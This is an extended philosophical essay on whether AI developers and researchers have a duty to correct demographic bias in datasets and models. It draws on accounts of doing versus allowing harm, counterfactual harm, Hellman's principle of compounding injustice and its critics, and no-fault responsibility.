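Suppose a researcher notices that a public collection of skin photographs contains few dark-skinned patients, and never uses it. Leaving the skew in place is an omission, which resembles one of Foot's examples of allowing harm, in which someone could warn a person but lets him walk into a trap. The researcher may have a positive duty to tell the collection's managers, which might take ten minutes. A duty to gather thousands of new photographs would be much harder to defend, as demanding duties of rescue generally are.

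A developer who trains a diagnostic model on biased photographs and releases it has failed to correct the bias, but this omission is part of an action. Similarly, if a driver doesn't brake at a crossing and hits a pedestrian, it would be odd to judge the failure to brake separately from the driving.

Models keep running after their developers stop acting, so we need to know when people act through objects. Quinn imagined a train carrying someone to rescue five people. The passenger could stop the train but lets it run over a person on the track to reach the five. Quinn thought this passenger does harm through the train, because the passenger controls it and intends it to continue. Woollard doesn't think intention is needed. A driver who is too frightened to swerve as the car skids towards a pedestrian doesn't intend a collision, but we still count the driver as doing what the car does.

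That supports treating the model's effects as the developer's doing, but less strongly than in the driver's case. Woollard says that nobody relates to a driverless car quite as a driver relates to an ordinary one, and that we may need new conventions to decide whose action the car's behaviour is. A diagnostic model raises the same difficulty, and there is also a doctor between the developer and the patient.

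Whether a biased model does harm or allows it also depends on the kind of error. In the screening example, most of the model's errors for group B lead to needless tests. If the test is a biopsy, a wrong score leads a doctor to cut into a healthy person, and we can trace that injury back to the model's release. When the model misses a tumour, the disease does the damage. If a clinician would have caught the tumour but the clinic now relies on the model instead, introducing the model is like taking away the firefighter's net. If nobody would otherwise have looked at the scan, releasing the model only fails to prevent harm. The care-management algorithm is similarly hard to classify because its low scores denied patients extra help but did not make them ill.

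Developers who discover the skew only after release are in a different position from the researcher who never used the photographs. The philosopher Nathan Hanna discusses someone who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If the poisoner must choose between giving the warning and saving five strangers from drowning, the warning seems to come first. But the poisoner may not run over an innocent person to deliver it. The duty to stop one's own earlier act from doing harm therefore seems stricter than an ordinary duty to help, but less strict than the duty not to injure. A developer who released the model in good faith is far less blameworthy than a poisoner, but has the same kind of reason to warn the clinics or withdraw the model.

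The third person publishes a method or a trained model that others deploy, as the Duke and Nvidia teams did before a stranger put PULSE online. Publishing is an action, but whether it does harm or enables it depends on what follows. If the publisher reports the bias clearly and a company still sells the model for use on dark-skinned patients, the company has made an informed choice, and the publisher has at most enabled the harm. A publisher who knows of the bias and keeps quiet is closer to the oil merchants. Disclosure changes what the publisher has done, even though the data stay the same. But a warning that the publisher expects nobody to read doesn't give anyone an informed choice. Someone who publishes only a method, which others train on their own data, passes on no skewed photographs and has less to disclose.

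### Better than no tool, worse than a fairer one

Even a developer who clearly acted may deny having harmed anyone. Suppose unaided clinicians err on 35 per cent of patients in both groups, while the low-cutoff tool errs on 5 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The tool then reduces the error rate for both groups, by 30 percentage points for A and 5 for B. Whether B has lost or gained depends on what the tool's results are compared with.

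| Compared with | Error rate in B | Effect of the low-cutoff tool on B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided clinicians | 35% | 5 points better |
| High cutoff for everyone | 5% | 25 points worse |
| Separate cutoffs | 5% | 25 points worse |

On the most widely accepted account of harm, an act harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) develop this account mathematically in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare the act with a default action, which need not be doing nothing. For a medicine the default might be a placebo, and for a medical decision it might be standard clinical policy. If that policy is to rely on unaided clinicians, the tool doesn't harm B on average.

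But an average can hide harm to individuals. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent recovery rate, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered untreated, and these make up 10 per cent of everyone treated.

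The same thing can happen in group B, where the clinicians would be wrong about 35 people and the tool is wrong about 30. If the 30 are all among the 35, five people gain and nobody loses. If they are 30 different people, 35 gain and 30 lose. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a developer who claims that the tool harms nobody has to compare its decision with the clinicians' decision for each patient.

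Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to defining harm by comparison with a default action. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has by definition done no harm, though the patient has clearly been harmed. The objection applies to biased tools too. Once every clinic used the low cutoff, it would be the default, and on this account its use could no longer harm anyone.

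Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead. They define an act as harming someone if it causes an outcome below this level and another act could have caused a better one. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs and decides not to, Robin isn't harmed, because he had no reason to expect them. An American waiter who gets no tip may be harmed, because tips are a normal part of the waiter's income. They apply the same idea to a system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human would probably have achieved, while the hospital might argue that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under it count. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default and offer no general rule for settling it.

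People can disagree about which alternatives to consider as much as about the default. In another of their examples, a driverless car steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer considers only those two options, but Bob adds a third, that the car could have alerted him and let him steer. A developer who compares releasing the tool with releasing nothing reasons like the manufacturer, and a patient in group B can reply that separate cutoffs were also possible.

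Frances Kamm's view favours the developer. To distinguish doing harm from allowing it, Kamm in most cases uses a baseline of what would happen if the agent did not intervene, which here means care without the tool. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* also starts from existing care, and argues that clinics should use an algorithm for the groups it serves well and withhold it from under-represented groups it could harm, as long as those groups' care stays the same. Since clinicians are wrong about 35 per cent of group B, this reasoning gives no ground for withholding the tool from B. If they were wrong about only 20 per cent, it would be a reason to use the tool only for group A.

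Computer scientists who write about "fairness without harm" often choose another baseline. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a method passes if no group loses accuracy compared with a single classifier trained on everyone's data. In the screening example, separate cutoffs would pass, and the high cutoff would fail because it makes A worse off. This test is useful for judging a proposed correction, but it can't show that the original classifier was harmless, because that classifier is the baseline.

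Existing care seems the right baseline if no better tool is available. If the developer has already tested separate cutoffs and the clinic could lawfully use them at little cost, it is much less clear why group B should expect only the care it had before. People's intuitions are a poor guide here because they change with the description. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 72 per cent of respondents chose a plan that would certainly save 200 of 600 people. Only 22 per cent chose the same plan when it was described as certain death for 400. Similarly, a company can say that its tool reduces errors in group B, while a critic says that the same tool leaves B far behind A.

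### Wronged without being harmed

Group B may have a complaint even if existing care is the right baseline. Suppose a council that has no duty to provide school lunches decides to provide them, and for no good reason gives the children from one estate half portions. Those children have more to eat than before, but they still have a complaint, because the council divided the food unfairly.

Elizabeth Anscombe's reply to Foot, published in the same issue, helps show when unequal help wrongs someone. She thought that a doctor who gives the whole dose of the scarce drug to one patient wrongs none of the other five, since the doctor did not owe it to any of them in particular. If the doctor gave it to nobody, all six could complain, because it was there and they needed it. She also thought it wrong to rescue rich people before poor ones out of contempt for the poor.

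If the clinic can use separate cutoffs, using the low cutoff for everyone resembles leaving the drug unused, because it causes 25 extra errors in group B without helping group A. If the clinic can't tell the groups apart, it has to choose between the low cutoff and the high one, and the low one spares 90 people in A. On Anscombe's view, that choice would wrong nobody unless it expressed contempt for B. If both cutoffs count as ways of giving aid, Foot's preference for helping more people favours the low one. Someone who thinks each group has a claim to equally good care will disagree with both Anscombe and Foot. But B's complaint is clearly stronger when correcting the disparity would not make A worse off.

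### What follows for premise 1

Under Premise 1, only those who cause a harm have a duty to correct it. This is too strong even if the distinction between doing and allowing harm holds. Foot, Quinn and Woollard argue that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, which is compatible with real duties to help. Foot's own examples include the duty to look after one's children or aged parents. A defender of the premise could make the weaker claim that people who did not cause a harm need not sacrifice as much to correct it. That would help the researcher who merely noticed the skew, but it would do less for the developer who released the model, who would also have to show that the release left nobody below a defensible baseline and did not distribute its benefits unfairly.

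If the distinction fails, premise 1 is harder to defend. On Rachels's view, someone who could easily have prevented a harm is not excused merely because they did not cause it. The researcher who noticed the skew and the developer who used the data would then differ only in such things as what they knew, what they could do and what they would have had to give up. Kagan (1991), in *Précis of The limits of morality*, also attacks the belief that there are limits to the sacrifices morality requires us to make for others. Developers who reject the distinction to show that releasing a biased model is no worse than ignoring one would therefore make ignoring one harder to excuse.

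## The duty not to compound an injustice

A bank's refusal to give someone a loan may look wrong if their credit is poor because employers discriminated against them. Yet the refusal usually leaves them no worse off than before they applied, so the bank seems only to have withheld a benefit. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, offers a reason why the refusal could be wrong even if the bank had no part in the discrimination.

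People who did not commit an injustice may still have duties to help build fairer institutions or to compensate the victims. Hellman argues that even someone who has already made a reasonable effort to fulfil those duties must also take the injustice into account when dealing with a victim.

### The principle and its cases

Hellman defines compounding an injustice as taking the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for an action that makes the victim's harm worse or more entrenched. Both people and institutions can do this. She argues that compounding an injustice always counts as a significant moral reason against the action, though other reasons can outweigh it. She chose the word "compound" because it can mean both mixing and making worse, and the actor's choice mixes with the earlier wrong and adds to the damage.

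Her first example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, and those who have left their abusers are at particular risk. A life insurer that sets prices by risk alone will therefore charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price, so the abuse now costs her money too.

Aliyah went to a school that was poor because the state distributed resources unjustly, and she left without the skills that many employers want. An employer who turns her down for lacking those skills may never think about the school. Hellman believes the employer still compounds the injustice. Employers choose their criteria and how much each one counts, and they do so in a society where some applicants had unjustly bad schooling. This case is why her definition covers the direct effects of an injustice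 as well as the injustice itself. She holds the employer less responsible than the state for Aliyah's position, but partly responsible for making it worse.

In one case, employers invite Darnell to fewer interviews because his name sounds Black, and hire him less often when they do meet him, so he earns less than he otherwise would. He applies for a mortgage. The lender knows that judging people by income excludes many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment, and chooses credit history, health and marital status. But these, like Darnell's income, may all have been affected by discrimination. A low salary can lead to a poor credit record, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

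Some acts make a victim's position worse without compounding the injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, recounts an example from Hellman's (2017) *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. A shop is struggling after a robbery, and a competitor opens down the street. The competitor adds to the effects of the robbery, but compounds the wrong only if the robbery or the shop's resulting weakness was a reason for opening there. Hellman's paper also draws on a 1969 American court case. The court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs, because it carried past discrimination into the present. The court allowed an exception for whatever safety and efficiency required, much as Hellman allows other reasons to outweigh the reason to avoid compounding injustice.

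### Why accurate data can still carry injustice

According to Hellman, using a predictive variable can compound injustice directly or indirectly. In the direct case, the variable predicts the outcome because of injustice. Suppose sex predicts loan repayment because employers underpay women. A lender who uses sex as a predictor then compounds that injustice. Eidelson describes how Hellman applies this idea to an Idaho law that gave men preference over women as administrators of a dead person's estate. In 1970 men may well have had more business experience on average, but if so, it was because society had steered generations of women away from business.

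In the indirect case, the variable might predict the outcome in any society, but injustice affects its value for different people. Income helps predict repayment for everyone, for example, and women have lower incomes partly because of discrimination. Deleting the column for sex stops a lender from using sex directly but leaves income in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a related view, that an American ZIP code is a proxy for race because past housing discrimination partly explains their correlation.

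Better data won't help Darnell if his record is already correct. Suppose a lender requires an income of $40,000. Darnell earns $36,000, but would have earned $42,000 if nobody had discriminated against him. The lender may be right about the risk of lending to him, because someone who earns $36,000 will find the payments harder to meet, whatever the reason for the low salary. With more data, the lender might estimate that risk more precisely and still refuse him.

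Some computer scientists define fairness as treating similar people similarly. The lender meets this standard if it also refuses a white applicant who earns $36,000. Hellman therefore argues that researchers working on fairer algorithms should not focus only on accuracy. She expects mistakes in data to become less common as collection improves, which would make injustice reflected in accurate data a larger part of the problem.

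She also thinks machine learning could help, for example, a lender that used to rely on income and credit score to find other variables that predict repayment equally well and are less affected by past injustice. But developers would have to design the algorithm to look for them. If such variables exist, requiring the model to use them should reduce accuracy only slightly. If the requirement makes predictions much worse, the developers have learned that their model relies heavily on the effects of injustice.

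### The argument and its difficulties

Applied to Darnell, the argument has four steps:

1. If someone takes an injustice or its direct effects as a reason for an act, and the act makes the victim's harm worse, there is a moral reason against the act.
2. Discrimination lowered Darnell's income, and the lender's data record that income correctly.
3. A lender who refuses Darnell because of his income takes a direct effect of discrimination as a reason, and makes the harm worse.
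4. So the lender has a moral reason not to refuse him, even though other people discriminated against him.

This argument could succeed even if only those who cause a harm have a duty to correct it. Hellman holds the lender partly responsible for the further disadvantage that its own refusal causes, and doesn't ask it to make up for what the employers did. The lender can truthfully reply that it never discriminated against Darnell, but this doesn't contradict any of the four steps.

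A critic could object to step 3 that the refusal leaves Darnell no poorer than before. Hellman can answer that an act may also entrench a harm. The discrimination lowered Darnell's salary, and the lower salary now keeps him from buying a house. This answer compares his position with the one he would have been in without the discrimination, when his $42,000 salary would have got him the loan. A lender who thinks that only Darnell's position before he applied is relevant will reject that comparison.

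Even if all four steps are sound, they establish only a pro tanto reason, and Hellman gives a case in which other reasons outweigh it. Suppose a woman's partner is abusive and was himself a victim of abuse. Leaving him would add to the harm he has suffered, but she need not stay and risk her own safety. His history is at most a reason to give him time to get help.

Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough that insurers should not charge Amy more. They could spread the cost over all their customers, though an insurer that did this alone might lose business to its competitors. Hellman therefore suggests a law may be necessary, and cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

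She is less definite about Aliyah and Darnell. The principle may help only applicants who fall slightly short of the standard. It might be enough to justify a loan to Darnell, who earns $36,000, but not to someone on $15,000 who could not make the payments. So whether a lender has a duty to lend to a particular person depends on the loan's risk as well as on the principle.

Step 2 raises a problem of knowledge, because the lender can see that Darnell's income is low but not why. Hellman replies that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against an act weakens as the act becomes less likely to compound an injustice. A lender with good grounds for believing that discrimination lowers women's pay has some reason not to rely on income, though we may want more certainty before making public policy.

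That reply works well for income, but less well for the unfamiliar patterns that machine learning can find. If a model finds that people who apply for loans late at night repay less often, nobody may know whether the pattern is connected to injustice. By Hellman's standard, the reason against using the time of application would be weak unless somebody investigated and found a connection.

Step 1 also raises the question of why only injustice counts. Hellman imagines Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and whose father and older brother are in prison. He commits a crime at 18, and the state later considers him for parole. Data suggest that people from such families are more likely to reoffend. It may seem wrong to count his family against him, even if his upbringing was bad luck and nobody wronged him. Hellman accepts that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune,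 but says she defends the narrower principle because she is more confident of it. But if misfortune matters just as much, a general concern for people who are badly off might explain our reactions to Amy and Darnell without any special principle about injustice.

### Other explanations of what seems wrong

In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a different duty better explains these reactions: a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. This duty doesn't depend on whether the injustice contributed to the actor's reasons.

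Suppose another applicant has lost as much to discrimination as Darnell, but the lender refuses the loan because the house is on a flood plain. If both refusals do equal harm, Lippert-Rasmussen's duty counts equally against both, while Hellman's principle counts only against the refusal based on Darnell's income. Anyone who finds that refusal more troubling has some reason to prefer Hellman's view. But Lippert-Rasmussen can explain the difference by adding a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice, which the article suggests may also play a part. That duty looks much like the part of Hellman's definition that concerns the actor's reasons, so the disagreement may partly be about whether to state one principle or two.

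Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate predictions can be objectionable, but denies that the causal history of a person's disadvantage makes them so. He finds two other concerns in Hellman's examples. By charging Amy more, the insurer makes life harder for someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own. That would be a reason against the higher price even if she had suffered an accident instead of abuse. The insurer also seems to accept the abuse as just another fact to use in setting prices.

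Eidelson supports the idea that this apparent acceptance is what troubles us by imagining a wealthy Black woman who recently immigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. An American organisation denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that holds only because of racial injustice in the United States. The decision hardly adds to any earlier injustice against her, but it seems objectionable in much the same way as the insurer's pricing.

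Eidelson argues that Hellman's objection has no force unless the decision-maker is exploiting an injustice. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding whom to release early. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state would find the test just as useful in a world without child abuse, so it is not exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their circumstances. By the same reasoning, Aliyah's employer would not be compounding an injustice, since employers would want skilled workers even if every school were good.

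According to Eidelson, Hellman replied in print that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself, whatever it expresses, and suggested that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson's example may be persuasive partly because the state has a strong reason not to release a violent person. Less is at stake when an employer compares two candidates for an office job, so it is easier to believe that the employer should give some weight to why Aliyah lacks a skill. That is enough for Hellman's argument, because she never claimed that the reason not to compound an injustice always outweighs other reasons.

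Eidelson's own explanation is that inequality does extra damage when it falls along lines of race or sex. If employers learn that few members of a group have a certain skill, they may start to treat membership as a sign of lacking it. Members then have less reason to acquire the skill, and the pattern continues. Where members of a group live near one another and rely on one another for contacts and opportunities, one person's bad luck also reduces the others' chances.

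Even perfect predictions would preserve such patterns, and real predictions tend to make them worse. People from disadvantaged groups who would do well often have less in common with other top performers, so a model that selects the safest choices is more likely to miss them.

Eidelson's objection depends on consequences, so it can disappear when a correction goes wrong. If a bank relaxed its lending rules and many of the new Black borrowers lost their homes, they might be worse off than if it had refused them, and the racial pattern might get worse too. Eidelson's account also covers some practices that don't involve past wrongs, such as an unnecessary height requirement for prison guards that excludes many women. Hellman accepts that her principle doesn't cover every such case, but it does give Darnell a complaint of his own. In Eidelson's account, the main reason to help Darnell is that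 this would improve the overall pattern.

### A test for the evidence

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two systems for directing police. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. After a report of violent crime, the other searches footage from cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers to the scene. Segregation and lack of investment have concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more police to them, and innocent residents suffer more stops and searches. Loi and colleagues think the predictive system is more unfair. They argue that Hellman cannot explain the difference, because both systems compound the injustice that concentrated the crime.

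They propose asking whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. To apply the test, we identify the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome, check whether that mechanism is part of an injustice, and then imagine removing the unjust part. Video of a crime passes the test because a camera would record the event in any society. Past crime records fail if segregation is why crime keeps happening in the same places, but they can pass for a busy railway station, where crowds attract thieves. When evidence fails, they recommend more caution about using it to impose burdens and see an additional reason to use it to help people.

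Loi and colleagues also apply the test to algorithms that decide who gets a scarce drug. Suppose the drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes. Injustice may have made diabetes more common in some communities, but the disease's effect on the drug is biological and would exist in a just world, so a diabetes diagnosis passes the test as evidence. Unstable housing may also predict poor results, because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store the medicine. This evidence fails the test, since the connection would disappear if everyone had fair access to housing and care. Loi and colleagues suggest helping these patients with housing or transport instead of denying them the drug.

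Hellman could account for both comparisons by weighing the reasons on the other side. Police have a strong reason to go where someone has just reported violence, and a weaker one to patrol a street where a crime might happen. Giving a patient a drug that won't work does little to reduce the harm of an earlier injustice, while a lift to the clinic might do a lot. Loi and colleagues say that refusing treatment compounds injustice in both drug cases. Their test may therefore help decide how strong Hellman's reason is, but it doesn't show that the reason was absent in either case.

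If the test replaced Hellman's principle, it would leave out many of the people she wants to protect. It identifies what she calls the direct case, where a variable predicts the outcome because of injustice. For example, Loi and colleagues say a ZIP code would probably stop predicting creditworthiness in a society without segregation or racial stratification. But the test tends to allow variables in the indirect case. A low income would make a loan harder to repay in a just society too, so the test seems to allow the use of Darnell's income and Aliyah's missing skills. This is close to Eidelson's position that a criterion doesn't exploit an injustice if it would be equally useful without one.

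### From the lender to the developer

Hellman's principle applies most clearly to the lender, who makes a decision about Darnell and bases it on his record. The developer never deals with him or refuses him anything. Hellman advises researchers to look for predictors that would compound less injustice, but she doesn't say whether a developer who ignores this advice compounds an injustice or only makes it easier for a lender to do so.

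Her discussion of Aliyah suggests a way to include the developer. The employer is partly responsible because it chooses the criteria and decides how much each one counts. If a lender buys a finished credit model, the developer has chosen the criteria, and the developer's training procedure has set their weights. If the lender automatically refuses everyone below a cutoff, nobody there may know that Darnell's credit history counted against him. It would be strange if the developer stopped being responsible for its choice of criteria because a lender bought the model. The lender is also responsible because it decided to use the model.

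This argument applies to developers only as far as they make the relevant choices. If a bank's contract specifies the target and every feature, the developer may only have enabled the bank to compound an injustice. A researcher who publishes a general method for fitting credit models has chosen no criteria for judging borrowers. The intended use also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wrongly rating more Black prisoners as high risk seems unfair if the rating keeps them in prison, but not if it gets them useful services. A model that brings victims of injustice extra help doesn't worsen the harm done to them, so the developer needs some idea of what buyers will do with the scores.

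A developer can also affect more people than any one lender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Kathleen Creel and Hellman about borrowers whom an algorithm rejects for an arbitrary reason. They think this becomes a moral concern when the algorithm is so widely used that those borrowers cannot get a loan anywhere. Darnell's rejection isn't arbitrary in their sense, but their point about scale still applies. If one bank refuses him, he can try another, but that may not help if all the banks have bought the same model.

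Of the competing views, Eidelson's applies to developers as it stands, because it concerns effects on the pattern of inequality, and a developer with many customers may affect that pattern more than any single customer does. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty applies only if the developer causes the additional harm, so whether it applies depends on whether the developer does that harm or only enables it.

Whether Hellman's principle binds a developer also depends on the kind of dataset bias. The principle fits the care-management algorithm well, because the algorithm used low spending on Black patients, an effect of unequal care, as a reason to give sick people less help. If the skin-cancer classifier misses a tumour on dark skin, it does so because it was trained on too few similar examples, not because it counted an effect of past injustice against the patient, so the principle fits that case poorly.

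Hellman says that a collection can have too few images of Black people because of injustice, and that researchers may have committed that injustice themselves in how they gathered the data. But it is hard to see who took the injustice as a reason for missing the tumour. If developers have a duty to correct demographic skew that others caused, that duty must rest mainly on something else.

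## Responsibility without fault

A duty to correct demographic skew might rest on no-fault responsibility, which means being answerable for something and obliged to respond to it without being to blame for it. If such responsibility exists, developers may be right that the bias in their models is unintentional and still have to do something about it.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who kills a child running into the road. The driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed, so nobody can fairly blame him. Williams thought we would still expect him to feel differently from a bystander. Both wish the child had lived, but only the driver can think "I killed him" and want to make it up to the family. Williams called this feeling agent-regret.

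Smaller accidents can produce agent-regret too. Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* mentions spilling a pint in a pub. Most people who knock over a stranger's drink offer to buy another, even if they only slipped on a wet floor.

Wojtowicz also discusses a real driver, under the name Patricia, who hit and killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her. She grew impatient when friends told her it was "just an accident". "I hit him, I took his life," she said. Wojtowicz treats her as faultless and thinks her friends were right to tell her so, but also thinks they risked implying that she hadn't really done anything.

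Philosophers disagree about what agent-regret shows. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as a feeling about acts for which we are "causally but not morally responsible". Telech, in *Relation-Regret and Associative Luck*, considers the sceptical view that the driver can never be sure he took every precaution, so his guilt is understandable but mistaken. Joseph Raz thought the feeling was accurate, because the driver's own action has made him someone who killed a child, and he would rather not be that person. Raz's account explains the driver's pain better than it explains any duty he might have to others.

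### Prejudice absorbed from others

In *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, Fricker (2016) applies agent-regret to people who are prejudiced without knowing it. She starts from a disagreement about implicit bias, an automatic negative association with a stigmatised group. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that we should not blame people for a bias they are completely unaware of and have only because they live in a sexist culture. Finding out about the bias doesn't immediately enable them to control it, either. Saul also worries that blame makes people defensive, when they need to admit that they are probably biased.

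In *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, Jules Holroyd replies that having a bias is different from acting on it. Culture may explain why someone has an association, but the person's own values seem to affect how much it influences them. In one set of experiments, people who thought it important in itself to avoid prejudice showed less bias than people who also worried about what others would think, even when a demanding task kept them from consciously controlling their responses. Holroyd concludes that people have some indirect control over their biases, much as they can learn to play the piano well by practising but not simply by deciding to. Holroyd also rejects the view that we can be blamed only for influences we are aware of, because so many unnoticed influences affect our decisions that, on that view, we would hardly be responsible for anything.

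The experiments are weaker support than they may seem, since people with less bias may find it easier to value fairness for its own sake. Holroyd also claims only to have defeated the main arguments against blame, not to have proved that blame is deserved. Saul agrees with Holroyd that we may blame people who know they are probably biased and do nothing about it.

Fricker accommodates both views with two versions of one example. A woman assesses writing samples for an academic job and, without realising it, rates men's work above women's. In the first version, some motive of her own, such as a wish to fit in, keeps her from responding properly to the evidence. Fricker thinks she is to blame, just as we blame selfish people who don't notice their selfishness. In the second, she has no such motive. She has absorbed the prejudice from society and has no reason to suspect it. Fricker considers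 her blameless because the fault is other people's, but still holds her answerable for her ratings.

Fricker holds that the assessor is answerable, partly because she would rightly feel ashamed if a candidate confronted her, and partly because we would otherwise have to accept things as they are. The second reason shows that holding the assessor answerable would be useful, but not that she is answerable. The first reason is better, though someone who thinks the lorry driver's guilt is mistaken will say the same about the assessor's shame.

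Unlike the lorry driver, who was unlucky in how his driving turned out, the assessor was unlucky in the beliefs she started with. Fricker therefore compares her to Oedipus, who in Greek legend killed his father and married his mother without being able to know who they were. Similarly, a developer with a biased dataset may deliberately train and release a model without realising how it will affect some patients.

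According to Fricker, an assessor who discovers her prejudice should withdraw her ratings and have independent people reassess the work, preferably without names. She should also tell her colleagues and press for anonymous assessment in future. She can't change the procedure alone, but once the appointing committee knows about the problem, it will usually have a duty to act too. The right change isn't always obvious. For example, if anonymity also hides how long candidates have been in the profession, readers can't make allowances for beginners.

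The philosopher David Enoch denies that people like the lorry driver are already responsible for what happened, but he thinks they have a duty to take responsibility afterwards and are at fault if they don't. Fricker rejects this account of the driver but agrees that failing to make amends would normally be a fault. On either view, a developer who innocently released a biased model would have to act after discovering the bias. Without having to accept blame, the developer might tell clinics which patients the model worked badly for, ask them to have those patients' scans read again, and change the tests the team runs before a release.

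### From prejudiced people to biased data

Aquino and colleagues adopt Fricker's claims that we are responsible for some things we should have known but didn't, and for some things we ought to be able to control but can't. They argue that interviewees who denied that healthcare AI is biased should have known, because the evidence was public. Other interviewees accepted that bias exists but implied that it was outside their control. Aquino and colleagues respond that parts of the problem fall within developers' own professional domain, which developers ought to be able to control, so developers are responsible "even if they did not cause the problem".

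This combines two separate claims from Fricker's discussion of when people are to blame. A developer who should have known about a bias is at fault for not knowing, unlike the second assessor, who had no reason to suspect anything. Fricker remarks that her readers are unlikely to be that innocent, and the same must be true of most people who now build medical AI. Aquino and colleagues could therefore have made a stronger charge against some of their interviewees, but only for what those people did or failed to do, because culpable ignorance doesn't make anyone responsible for a problem they had no part in.

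Williams's lorry driver doesn't show that researchers must correct bias they did not cause, because the driver did kill the child. Fricker says that agent-regret is appropriate when we cause something bad directly enough to count as having done it. The case may show that people can be responsible for a harm without being at fault, but not without causing it. Someone who believes that only those who cause a harm must correct it could agree with everything Williams said about the driver.

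The best reply is that developers do cause something, because they train and release the classifier even if they did not skew the photographs. The assessor likewise produced the ratings, although she did not create the prejudice in her society. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm those systems do. This reply makes developers answerable for their models, but it does not apply to a researcher who notices the skew and never uses the photographs. It is also less convincing when a model merely fails to prevent a harm.

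Researchers who did not cause a dataset's bias can be responsible for it only if responsibility does not require causation. Telech argues that something close to this kind of responsibility exists. Rainer Hoess, the grandson of the commandant of Auschwitz, was born 18 years after his grandfather's execution, so he can't have contributed to the killings there. He says he feels guilt about them, and he has visited the camp and spoken with victims' descendants. Telech thinks this response is fitting because Hoess's family is part of who he is. Telech also thinks it can be fitting for citizens to feel something similar about grave injustices their compatriots commit.

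Enoch suggests that people who have taken pride in their country's achievements may thereby have taken responsibility for its injustices. Some researchers are proud of machine learning as a field, and perhaps they have likewise taken responsibility for its faults. This argument is stronger if other researchers assembled the skewed dataset than if the bias came from hospitals or employers, to which the researcher has no special tie. Even in the first case, the argument supports only a reason to make some amends, which is much less than a duty to gather thousands of new photographs.

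### Other people's errors

Fricker writes about prejudice in a person's own thinking, whereas dataset bias is in records that other people made. One of her examples seems to favour developers. In it, a speaker who has been careless with the evidence confidently tells a listener something false. The listener has good reason to believe it, and Fricker says the error is entirely the speaker's fault. A developer who downloads a respected dataset closely resembles that listener.

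However, the example only settles who is at fault. Suppose the false statement was about a train time, and the listener has passed it on to a friend. If the listener learns the right time before the friend leaves home, the listener ought to ring the friend, even though someone else was careless. Fricker held the second assessor answerable even though the assessor had also got her prejudice from other people.

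Saul thinks it is unfair to blame people for their implicit biases, partly because they can't see them. Developers may have a weaker excuse, because anyone with access to a collection of photographs can count how many show dark skin. A developer who adapts another company's model may not be able to see the training data, but can usually still test the model on patients from different groups.

### What developers ought to be able to control

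Appealing to what developers "should be able to control" also risks circularity. Some developers deny that dealing with bias is their job, and telling them that they ought to be able to control it comes close to repeating that it is. Fricker says that what people should be able to control depends on a reasonable standard, and that we have to argue about what is reasonable in the circumstances. She doesn't claim that the phrase can settle such disputes.

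To avoid the circle, we need a reason for the standard that doesn't already assume a duty to correct bias. Lorry drivers ought to be able to stop at a crossing because lorries can kill people. We can know that without first deciding what a driver owes to someone he has hit. Similarly, people who offer a diagnostic model ought to be able to find out which patients it works for, because a wrong result can lead to a patient's death. Holroyd's idea of indirect control makes this demand more realistic. Developers can't change which patients a hospital photographed ten years ago, but they can check each group's results, give some examples more weight or limit what they say the model is for.

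That answers the charge of circularity, but the argument now depends mostly on the danger to patients and very little on Fricker. It also covers only what developers can reasonably do about the model, and doesn't show that they ought to be able to control who gets to see a dermatologist. Professional standards may partly determine what a developer should know and be able to do, but those standards need their own justification.

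### When ignorance is an excuse

*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that philosophers have proposed for blaming someone. The person must be a moral agent who caused the outcome, had the relevant knowledge, acted freely and did something wrong. The paper identifies causation and knowledge as the main difficulties in blaming AI developers. As more biases become public, developers find it harder to claim they did not know about them.

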